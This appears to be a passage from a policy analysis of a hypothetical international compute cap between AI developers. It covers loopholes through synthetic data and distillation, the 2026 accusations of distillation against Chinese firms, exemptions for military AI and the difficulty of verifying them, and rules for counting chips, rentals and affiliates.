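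The amounts of compute behind these shares are small next to A's stock, though the shares look alarming. At the speed assumed earlier, A's 1,000,000 H100-equivalents perform 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day, so they could generate all eight sets of candidates in about eleven hours. For purchased data to add a tenth to A's compute, outside firms would have to keep roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents running for A all year. At that scale the arrangement is close to renting chips, except that A pays by the token instead of by the hour. An agreement that counted rented chips but not purchased data would therefore give A a good reason to rewrite its rental contracts as data purchases.

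The outside firm matters only if the cap covers inference. If the cap covers only training, A could generate the data in its own data centres and none of that work would count toward the cap.

### How much distillation can replace

Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the technique legitimate in itself. In one well-documented case, DeepSeek used answers from its reasoning model R1 to train several smaller Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba had already pre-trained and published. Epoch AI compares the models' scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

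| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student uses about a fifth as many parameters per token as R1. It nearly matches R1 on MATH but scores about 30% lower on the other two tests. Epoch AI finds that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. The group is wary of such a large difference between tests and prefers evidence from broader sets of tests.

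That evidence is weaker. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. By the formula above, that means a sixth of the training compute, not counting the compute used to make the data. But distillation was only one part of the process, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse on some other tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI's estimate of a severalfold gain is loose because some of the examples measure savings in tokens and others in parameters.

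Distillation also needs surprisingly little data. Epoch AI puts the amount needed to distil R1 at around 4 billion tokens. R1 would use about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to write them:

2 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10²⁰

Training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over 10,000 times as much. The student's developer benefits from that training and pays only for the answers. The developer still needs a reasonably good model to start from, which someone also has to pre-train.

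The count also depends on where the teacher model runs. A uses its own chips if it downloads a model with published weights and generates the answers itself, but it uses B's chips if it sends its questions to B. Under a cap on operations performed rather than chips held, the operations used to generate those answers would count as B's compute, so each FLOP B spent on them would raise A's ceiling by two, unless B would have used the chips for something else anyway.

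### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed claims that rivals distilled its models. In February it accused three Chinese developers of holding 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, covers later cases. Infobae and an unwire.hk article, *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026), break those cases down by company.

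| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million, June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000, March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
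| SenseTime | – | no figure |

The September figures add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total, though some of the increase may come from better detection. In a letter of 10 June, Anthropic had already accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the two figures shouldn't be added.

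SenseTime's case differs because it allegedly involves a purchase. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports Anthropic's claim that SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts from third-party data vendors. If the claim is true, a developer can distil a rival's model without opening an account with the rival.

Other American companies and agencies have made similar accusations. Google reported an attack using 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions and collected its models' outputs, Just Security reports. In April the White House accused actors based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8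 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory alleging that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens across millions of interactions since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

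These remain allegations. Anthropic can see the traffic on its own service and says it identified the companies behind the February campaigns with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, other companies' observations. Outsiders can't check most of that evidence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making the allegations. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* points out that cheaper models could undercut the company as it prepares to sell shares to the public.

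Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to NDTV Profit's source outside business hours. Alibaba did not immediately answer questions about the June letter. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond when the joint advisory came out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

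China's Commerce Ministry answered for them, calling the accusations groundless. It also described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. In July, Beijing had accused American companies of training their models on Chinese examples (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026). *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites a report of such a case, in which the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data.

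Independent researchers have questioned some of the American claims. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several saw no evidence that Moonshot had distilled its Kimi K3 model from an American one, and that some credited its technical innovations.

Even accurate counts of exchanges would not show how much compute the accused companies saved, because an exchange can be a one-line answer or a long programming session. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times the amount needed to distil R1, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model. But the published accounts don't compare a model trained on Claude's answers with the same model trained without them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also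 notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

The two main accusers also stress different things about compute. The NSA says that distillation could let Chinese companies narrow the gap without spending as much on computing power, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Anthropic says that extraction at scale still requires advanced chips and that export controls therefore limit it. Both can be right, because a company that distills a rival's model avoids much of the research behind it but still needs compute to train on the outputs it collects.

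Anthropic alleges that Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from Kimi. This would matter for a compute cap even if nobody trained on the answers, because a company that served its customers on a rival's chips would free its own for research.

### Why distillation mainly helps a follower

Distillation, in which B trains a student model on the outputs of A's model, can bring B close to A's best available model with much less compute, but B has to do its own research to go further. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, says that distillation doesn't reproduce the full capabilities of American models (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). He has a political reason to say so, but the R1 experiment also supports his claim, since every student scored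 below its teacher on every test.

Small models lose the most when they are trained on a larger model's outputs. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. Models also usually learn to reason across many kinds of task through their own trial and error, so the follower still needs training environments and the compute to run them.

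A follower can collect data quickly. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Training on the data takes longer, as does training with a copied method.

The leader can also withhold its best model or protect it more heavily. Anthropic claims, according to Infobae, that Zhipu tried to extract the cyber capabilities of Fable, one of Anthropic's most advanced models, then switched to an older model because Fable's defences were too hard to get past. But the leader loses sales if it withholds a model from the public.

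Under a 2-to-1 cap, a severalfold saving in compute would let B match A's latest public model, and A would lead only in what it hadn't released. But B would depend on A's progress. The AI Futures Project expects that slower American development would also slow Chinese companies, because the models they distil would be less capable.

B could avoid depending on A by generating synthetic data with its own models, but that takes compute. In the earlier example, generating eight candidates for every answer kept took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly three times as much as training on the kept answers. If B's cap or budget covers inference, generating better data leaves B with less compute for everything else.

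### Stockpiling before the cap starts

If the parties announce a cap months before it takes effect, a developer can use the time to generate data. Suppose A devotes a tenth of its chips to this for 30 days. At the speed assumed above, those chips perform about 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for a model with 100 billion active parameters to generate 5 × 10¹⁴ tokens. If A keeps one in eight, it has about 65 trillion tokens, more than six times the dataset in the earlier example. Real output would probably be lower, because chips tend to run below their training speed when they generate text.

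The AI Futures Project names data stockpiling as one of the biggest pitfalls of a temporary pause in which companies would have to use all their compute for outside customers. Companies couldn't train models during the pause, but they could build up a large store of data by the time it ended.

A stockpile of synthetic data becomes less useful as newer models overtake the one that wrote it, though, because it contains only what that older model could write. Recorded attempts at reinforcement learning tasks probably lose their value fastest, since a model learns best from its own current mistakes. Environments should stay useful for longer, because a new model can attempt the same tasks, at least until they become too easy.

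Both companies can stockpile, and A, with twice the chips, can make twice as much. If both expect the cap, their stockpiles may have the same ratio as their chips. But the company that the cap would slow down more has a stronger reason to prepare, and that is usually A.

### Rules on data and their costs

The AI Futures Project proposes two promises to accompany its minimum share of compute for outside customers. Companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data, and not to train on customer data or anything else they keep from serving customers. Without the first promise, an outside company could buy access to a developer's model, use it to generate and grade data, and sell the result back to the developer, which would report all the compute used as serving customers.

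A ban on buying AI-generated data would also affect a lot of ordinary trade. Data vendors use models to draft, translate and label text, and the experts they hire may use chatbots without telling anyone. To comply strictly, a vendor would have to prove that people wrote everything it sold, which would raise the price of expert data and shut out vendors that couldn't prove it. Unless the ban covered only parties to the cap, it would also affect small developers that buy synthetic data because they can't afford to make it. Everyone could still use free datasets.

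A developer that promised not to train on customer data would lose its best record of where its model fails. The developer with more customers, likely A under a 2-to-1 cap, would lose more. Customers would gain some privacy, but a business that wants a model trained on its own documents would need an exception.

A gentler rule would count the compute used to generate purchased data. The vendor would report which model it used and how many tokens that model processed and generated, including those in rejected candidates, and the buyer would add the compute to its own total. In the example with eight candidates, A's count for the project would rise from 6 × 10²⁴ to 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the cap applied to chips held, the parties could convert the extra 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP into about 1,270 H100-equivalents running for a year.

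Vendors would have to keep detailed records and reveal how much data they discard, which is probably a trade secret. Many of them rent models whose developers don't publish parameter counts, so the agreement would need standard estimates. It would also need a rule for when a vendor sells the same dataset to ten companies. Counting the full amount against each buyer's cap would count the same compute ten times and discourage vendors from selling widely. It would be accurate to count a tenth against each, but a vendor could then add fake buyers to shrink A's share.

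An exemption for small purchases would spare most businesses this work. If it covered data that took less than 10²³ FLOP to generate, a vendor using a model with 100 billion active parameters could sell 500 billion tokens without filing a report. The 4 billion tokens needed to distil R1 would fall far below that limit. Lowering the limit to include them would make small vendors file reports again and still add only 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to the buyer's count, because the rule counts the compute used to generate the answers but not the compute used to train the model that produced them. For distillation, a direct promise by A and B not to train on each other's outputs would work better than counting the compute behind purchased data.

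Enforcing such a promise would require controls on access to the models, and part of the burden would fall on ordinary customers. Anthropic has already tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers had used those routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware notes that stopping the resale of other people's conversations is harder, since the accounts that produced them may be legitimate.

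SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, has examined a similar problem in export controls on training data. Because data crosses borders electronically, authorities see much less of it than of physical goods and have to rely on audits and digital forensics. SIPRI also warns that controls on all widely useful datasets would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. Data that a buyer commissions for a particular purpose is easier to classify, because the selection and labelling show its intended use. A cap could start with commissioned datasets and exempt off-the-shelf ones, though A might then ask its supplier to put the same data in a public catalogue.

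To deal with stockpiles of synthetic data, the parties could start counting on the day they announce the cap, or list the synthetic data each company holds when the cap begins. Counting from the announcement would restrict companies before they had received anything in return. A list would expose valuable datasets to auditors, and a company could easily leave a copy off it. The parties could also start the cap soon after announcing it, which would put little burden on ordinary businesses but leave less time to prepare for inspections.

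## Military AI outside the cap

An agreement might leave military chips out of the count altogether. A and B are countries here, and each country's total includes the chips of all its companies. Suppose A declares 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and B declares 500,000, which puts A at its 2-to-1 limit. A's armed forces hold another 500,000 that the agreement exempts. If A can turn them to general AI development, the real ratio is

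(1,000,000 + 500,000) ÷ 500,000 = 3 to 1

A has broken no rule, and B may know exactly how many exempt chips there are. If only half of them suit general development, the ratio is 2.5 to 1. B could restore the 2 to 1 ratio by building an exempt cluster of 250,000 chips, so the exemption gives both countries a reason to buy chips for their militaries. Unless B grows, the exempt category is also the only one in which A can still add chips, much as cruisers were for the navies of the 1920s.

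B could also use the exemption to hold A back. If B transfers 100,000 declared chips to its army, its declared total falls to 400,000 and A's ceiling falls to 800,000, though B still has all 500,000. Without an exemption, B would have to hide chips to lower A's ceiling this way.

### Why states exempt military AI

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has such an exemption, though it covers rules on safety and rights, not limits on compute. *Article 2*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private company does the work. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, the explanatory note to the article, bases the exemption on the EU's founding treaty, which leaves national security to the member states, and on international law, which already governs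 defence policy.

Because of the word "exclusively", a model that a company sells to both an army and a bank would not qualify. But Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security is hard to separate in practice from public security, which the Act covers.

Lamberth and Scharre observe in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that governments also resist limits on any weapon with high military value, even one that could do great harm, and many armed forces expect AI to change warfare. Governments are much more willing to restrict a rival's military, as the American H200 rule does, but a cap between A and B would have to treat both armies alike.

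An agreement can also restrict systems based on what they do instead of who uses them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes monitoring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents while allowing safe AI with a specific application, such as self-driving cars.

### Who uses the model, and who owns the chips

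"Military AI" covers several arrangements, and an exemption would affect the count differently in each.

| Arrangement | Who usually holds the chips | What an exemption removes from the count |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers use a commercial model | A cloud company | Inference for military users |
| A company trains or adapts a model for the military | A developer or cloud company | The chips used for that training, while it lasts |
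| The state owns a cluster | The armed forces or another state body | Every chip in the cluster |

The Pentagon's internal AI portal, GenAI.mil, is an example of the first arrangement. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini there on 31 August. A cap that exempted such use would depend on the companies' own records of which work was military. If A's companies labelled a tenth of their 1,000,000 H100-equivalents as military, they could buy another 100,000.

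Models adapted for the military usually start as commercial models. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon has begun to deploy "military-tuned" versions of leading models. The extra training may take only a few weeks, and the chips can then return to civilian work, so an exemption from the cap would need a start and end date for each project.

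State-owned clusters may be no easier to set apart, because their hardware and much of their work can be ordinary. *NPS Unveils NVIDIA-Built AI Supercomputer* (Edwards, 2026) describes a new machine at the US Naval Postgraduate School that will be used for weather models and for research on cybersecurity, oceans and operations. The machine is an Nvidia DGX GB300, which businesses also buy.

A would need to convert an exempt cluster only briefly. At the speed assumed earlier, 500,000 H100-equivalents perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, nearly 400 times the estimate for training DeepSeek's R1. A could then return the chips to the army before the next annual inspection.

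### What crosses the boundary without moving a chip

A trained model is a file. At two bytes per parameter, a 100-billion-parameter model takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If the army trains the model and a company runs it, the company uses its counted chips only for inference. The company could also distil the army's model.

Research findings are smaller still. Experiments use far more of a developer's compute than final training runs, so A could move most of its experiments to the exempt cluster and keep only the final runs on counted chips. The company would need to learn which methods worked, and the gain would look to B like ordinary algorithmic progress.

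People would carry some of this knowledge from military projects to companies even if nobody intended it. An engineer who spends a year on a military project and then returns to a company remembers which experiments failed. The agreement could require a waiting period before such moves, but in a field with few leading researchers that would hurt both the military and the company.

Secrecy makes these transfers harder. If A classifies the project, an engineer who uses its methods elsewhere may be committing a crime, and files are hard to take off an isolated network. But A's government decides what to classify and can release a useful method at any time. It could also train a general model for its own use on the exempt cluster, which would require no transfer.

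### What is public in 2026

Much more is public about the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies than about its compute. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to use technology from OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI on classified networks, according to To Vima's *ΗΠΑ* (2026). TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* lists Oracle as an eighth company and notes that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also supply the computers that run the models, so the Pentagon can use existing secure clouds instead of building everything itself. More than 1.3 million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors have used GenAI.mil, according to bzh.life's *Пентагон уклав угоди з техгігантами, щоб інтегрувати ШІ у засекречені військові мережі*.

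Anthropic is the exception because the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, a label the company is challenging in court. Its Claude models had been among the few on classified networks, but in September Vincent reported that the department would move all its classified work to other suppliers by October. If the cap applied to companies instead of countries, exempting defence work would therefore allow OpenAI and Google extra compute that Anthropic could not get.

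The Pentagon also wants more chips of its own. It requested $29.5 billion for the 2027 fiscal year for its "AI Arsenal", a plan for government-owned data centres, supercomputers and AI chips (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*). Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, doubts that the money matches the ambition. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, the whole sum would buy about 940,000 H100s, and half of it about 470,000. Buildings and power equipment would take a large share, though newer chips offer more computing power for the money. A rich country could therefore plausibly have an exempt cluster of 500,000 H100s within a few years.

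There seems to be no public total for the AI chips that the American military owns or rents. The best counts sort chips by owner, so a chip that Amazon rents to the Pentagon is counted as Amazon's. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. Hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, gives a rough estimate of more than five million AI chips for the United States alone.

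There is less evidence on China. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatBIT, a language model that China's People's Liberation Army has demonstrated for command work, along with a drone carrier and a robotic patrol ship. The list does not show how many chips the Chinese military uses or which Chinese developers it pays. More evidence is available on the United States partly because the Pentagon publicises its contracts, so the short Chinese list does not imply a small programme.

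Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large, secret, state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet. They expected this might change as governments came to see how advanced AI could increase their power.

### Proof and secrecy

B would want proof that A's military chips are not doing general AI development, but that proof might expose A's weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem explains why states so seldom agree to limit weapons. An agreement has to be transparent enough that cheating would probably be detected, but secure enough that the inspecting side does not gain a large military advantage. For example, an inspector who enters a base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

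Their model puts the need for transparency as an inequality. If future gains count as much as present ones, an agreement without inspections can hold only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that spies or satellites detect an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the two countries save by avoiding an arms race or war, G is what the cheater gains from success, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the cheater's expected loss and the right side is its expected gain.

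Suppose λ is 10%, S is 20, G is 50 and k is 1, so the right side is 4. The left side is 2.9 if τ is 5%, which makes cheating worthwhile, and 7.4 if τ is 30%, which doesn't. The agreement deters cheating only if τ is at least 11%.

Inspections make violations easier to detect, but they also improve the inspecting country's prospects in a war against the inspected one. If that advantage is large enough, the inspecting country does better by breaking the agreement and using what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman find that governments feared this in several cases. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to exploit them in trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have shown where its forces were weak. Governments could still agree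 to limit capital ships because spies could reliably check construction without inspectors.

An inspector at a commercial data centre mostly sees trade secrets, whereas a training log at a military site could reveal which sensors an army relies on, which targets it expects and where its models fail. The cluster may also be on a base that holds unrelated secrets, and disclosing its location could help an enemy bomb it.

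In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why states accept nuclear inspections more easily than AI inspections. A visit to a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but AI is used throughout both the economy and the armed forces, and its civilian and military versions look almost the same. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspectors cannot check compliance without seeing secrets that states won't show. Their argument is strongest for limits on algorithms or uses. A limit on the number of chips requires less intrusive inspection, because an inspector can count chips without seeing what they run.

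Even a thorough inspection of the software might prove little because, as Lamberth and Scharre point out, a state could change the software as soon as the inspectors left. Permanent monitoring would detect such changes, but an innocent update on the eve of a conflict could then set off an alert and look like cheating.

The parties could reduce the problem by keeping AI data centres off sensitive bases. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that special hardware might one day let a secret site prove, without revealing its work, that it is not training powerful models. Vaynman argues in a later book that rivals sometimes accept intensive verification when a change of leadership or social unrest makes the future uncertain.

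### Four ways to treat military compute

| Treatment | What inspectors must check | Who would object | What remains open to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt all military compute | Which chips really belong to the military | The country with the smaller military programme | General development on any exempt chip |
| Exempt narrow systems, such as guidance and targeting | What each exempt cluster runs | Armed forces and their contractors | General training under a narrow label |
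| Count all compute | The number and type of chips at every site, including bases | Armed forces, and companies that lose room to them | Undeclared sites |
| Set a military quota inside the total | The same count, plus the limits of the military sites | Armed forces that expect to outgrow the quota | General development within the quota |

A full exemption would be the easiest option to sign, and it would do little harm while military clusters are small. If A's army had 20,000 H100-equivalents, the real ratio would be 2.04 to 1. But the exemption would let the army's total grow to 500,000 or more. A's companies could also sell chips to the army and keep using them under a defence contract, so inspectors would still have to examine sales and contracts.

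Exempting only narrow systems seems like a fair compromise, since missile guidance software does not help anyone build a better chatbot, but it would require the most intrusive inspections of any option. Inspectors would have to know what a cluster runs before they could decide whether it counts toward the cap. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles faced a similar problem with two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which was banned. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts that they told the missiles apart with a neutron detector. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable instrument for AI.

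Defining the exemption would also be difficult. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest a behaviour-based test that counts a system as an AI weapon if it needs modern AI to work and the AI helps to select targets or advises on lethal force. They designed the test to bring such systems under closer oversight. If it were used to grant exemptions, it would exempt too much, because systems that advise commanders can run on general language models like ChatBIT. Pruet and colleagues add that general models are taking over specialised functions, so a definition that works now may not work in a few years.

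A simpler test is the size of the cluster. Scher and colleagues would leave training runs below 10²² FLOP unmonitored. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents reaches that figure in about seven hours, and A's 500,000 reach it in 50 seconds, so the owner of a very large cluster would struggle to explain why small targeting models need it. The agreement could limit the exemption to small sites, but A might then link many of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that progress in distributed training could make linked sites useful for large runs.

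Counting all chips, military and civilian, avoids these arguments about use. Lamberth and Scharre write that Cold War negotiators made the same choice when they limited whole classes of missiles instead of only the nuclear-armed ones. Under this rule, A would count 1,500,000 H100-equivalents against a ceiling of 1,000,000 and have to give up 500,000. Every chip the army kept would leave one fewer for A's companies, so they might oppose the rule as strongly as the generals.

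B might not need to enter the largest military sites to check the count. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A single cluster of 500,000 would use about 50 times as much power and be very hard to hide. If A spread the same chips over a hundred buildings, satellites might miss them, and B would have to ask for access to the places A most wants to keep closed.

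A quota keeps the full count but lets each army keep its work private. Suppose each country may reserve up to 20% of its total, which gives A's army 200,000 H100-equivalents and B's army 100,000. The worst case is that A uses its whole quota for general development while B uses its own only for weapons. A would then have 1,000,000 for general development and B would have 400,000, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. In general, with a cap of r and a quota of q,

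worst ratio = r ÷ (1 − q)

A 10% quota keeps abuse from pushing the compute ratio above about 2.2 to 1. No other option that keeps military work secret limits abuse this way, so the quota is the most promising of the four. Generals would object that a war could require more than 20%, and both armies would probably use their quotas once each knew the other had one. The quota also doesn't stop weights and findings from leaving the military site, so A's companies could still benefit from what the army trains.

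Separate equipment would make those leaks harder. Vaynman and Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, suggest that leading states and companies require military AI to run on distinct hardware or isolated networks, so that outsiders can tell it from civilian AI. Inspectors could then check for connections at the edge of a military site without reading the work inside. But separate equipment would cost more than sharing commercial clouds, and the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements bring its systems closer to the commercial ones.

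## Defining what the cap covers and when it changes

Before signing a 2-to-1 cap, companies A and B have to agree on how to count chips and which company's total each one belongs to. Their choice of definitions can more than double the measured ratio for the same chips.

### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

A cap can apply to chips held, FLOP performed or the largest training run. Counting FLOP would reflect how heavily each company uses its chips, but a company could then keep an idle reserve and switch it on if the agreement broke down. The AI Futures Project calls compute that an international agreement keeps out of capability work "dry tinder", because it could set off very fast progress once the agreement dissolved. A limit on the largest run is easy to state but leaves out most of what a developer does. Chips held are probably the best basis for a ratio, although the parties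 have to convert many types of chip into one unit.

Number formats make a compute cap harder to define. A chip can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and it usually processes shorter numbers faster but less precisely. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as either 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or a total processing performance of 15,824. Total processing performance, which the H200 rule also uses, is speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits. The two definitions match for the H100, since 989 × 16 = 15,824, but they can give different results for other chips.

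Suppose a new chip performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 12,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers.

| Conversion | Calculation | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on 16-bit numbers | 2,000 ÷ 989 | 2.0 |
| Highest processing score | (12,000 × 4) ÷ 15,824 | 3.0 |
| Highest speed in any format | 12,000 ÷ 989 | 12.1 |

If A had 300,000 of these chips and B had 300,000 H100s, the ratio of A's compute to B's could be 2 to 1, 3 to 1 or 12 to 1, depending on the conversion used. The 16-bit conversion is fair while A trains with 16-bit numbers. If A's researchers learn to train reliably with 4-bit numbers, A gets more work from the same chips, but its compute count stays the same.

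Scher and colleagues count FLOP performed as the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher. A run of 10²⁴ operations on 8-bit numbers has a 16-bit equivalent of half that, but it counts as the full 10²⁴, so a developer can't lower its count by switching to shorter numbers.

A cluster falls under their monitoring rules if either its speed or its memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes between them. They think memory matters less than speed overall, but added the memory limit to make it harder to spread an illegal training run across many small clusters.

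Taking the higher figure is cautious under an absolute limit but not under a ratio, because B's count also sets A's ceiling. Suppose B has 500,000 chips with half an H100's speed and twice its memory. They count as 250,000 H100s by speed and 1,000,000 by memory, so using the higher figure would let A have 2,000,000 H100s. The parties could avoid this by applying the 2-to-1 limit to speed and memory separately.

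### Owner, tenant or beneficiary

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A cap on the chips a developer owns would barely affect them, so the cap has to count rented compute toward the developer renting it.

One lease can considerably change the ratio between two developers' compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while Anthropic probably had 1 million or more. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The table applies the Colossus 1 lease to the 2025 figures and counts compute by tenant.

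| | Anthropic | xAI | Anthropic to xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lease | 1,000,000 | 650,000 | 1.5 to 1 |
| After the lease | 1,300,000 | 350,000 | 3.7 to 1 |

The real change was probably smaller, because xAI was also expanding Colossus 2. But under a 2-to-1 cap, a lease like this could put the tenant over its limit as soon as the lease took effect.

The cap also needs to specify the period over which rentals are counted. If A rented 1,200,000 H100-equivalents for one month and none for the rest of the year, its yearly average would be 100,000. But at the speed assumed earlier, it could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in that month, enough for a very large training run. A monthly count would include all 1,200,000. Chips that A has reserved should count even when idle, because no one else can use them.

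A company can also benefit from chips it doesn't control. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers and shares some of the revenue with OpenAI. Epoch AI calls it debatable whether this compute belongs to OpenAI. Including it would raise OpenAI's total from about 1.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.1 million, and Anthropic's would rise by a similar proportion, so the ratio between them would hardly change. But if A had such an arrangement and B did not, A could send its customers to the cloud provider and use its own chips for research. Counting hosted inference whenever the developer shares the revenue would prevent this. That rule would not count other companies' use of B's free, published models, which B may not know about.

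### Affiliates and mergers

A cap could cover a whole company or only its AI laboratory. Google had roughly 4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, or about 2.4 times OpenAI's total. But about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and other services use part of the rest. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, uses slightly under half, which would put it roughly level with OpenAI. Google would therefore exceed a 2-to-1 cap only if the cap covered the whole company.

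Counting only the laboratory's chips seems fairer to a parent company that also rents chips to others. But it lets the parent move chips from its cloud business to the laboratory before an audit detects the transfer. A workable rule might count the chips the laboratory uses or could claim at short notice, and require the parent to report large transfers.

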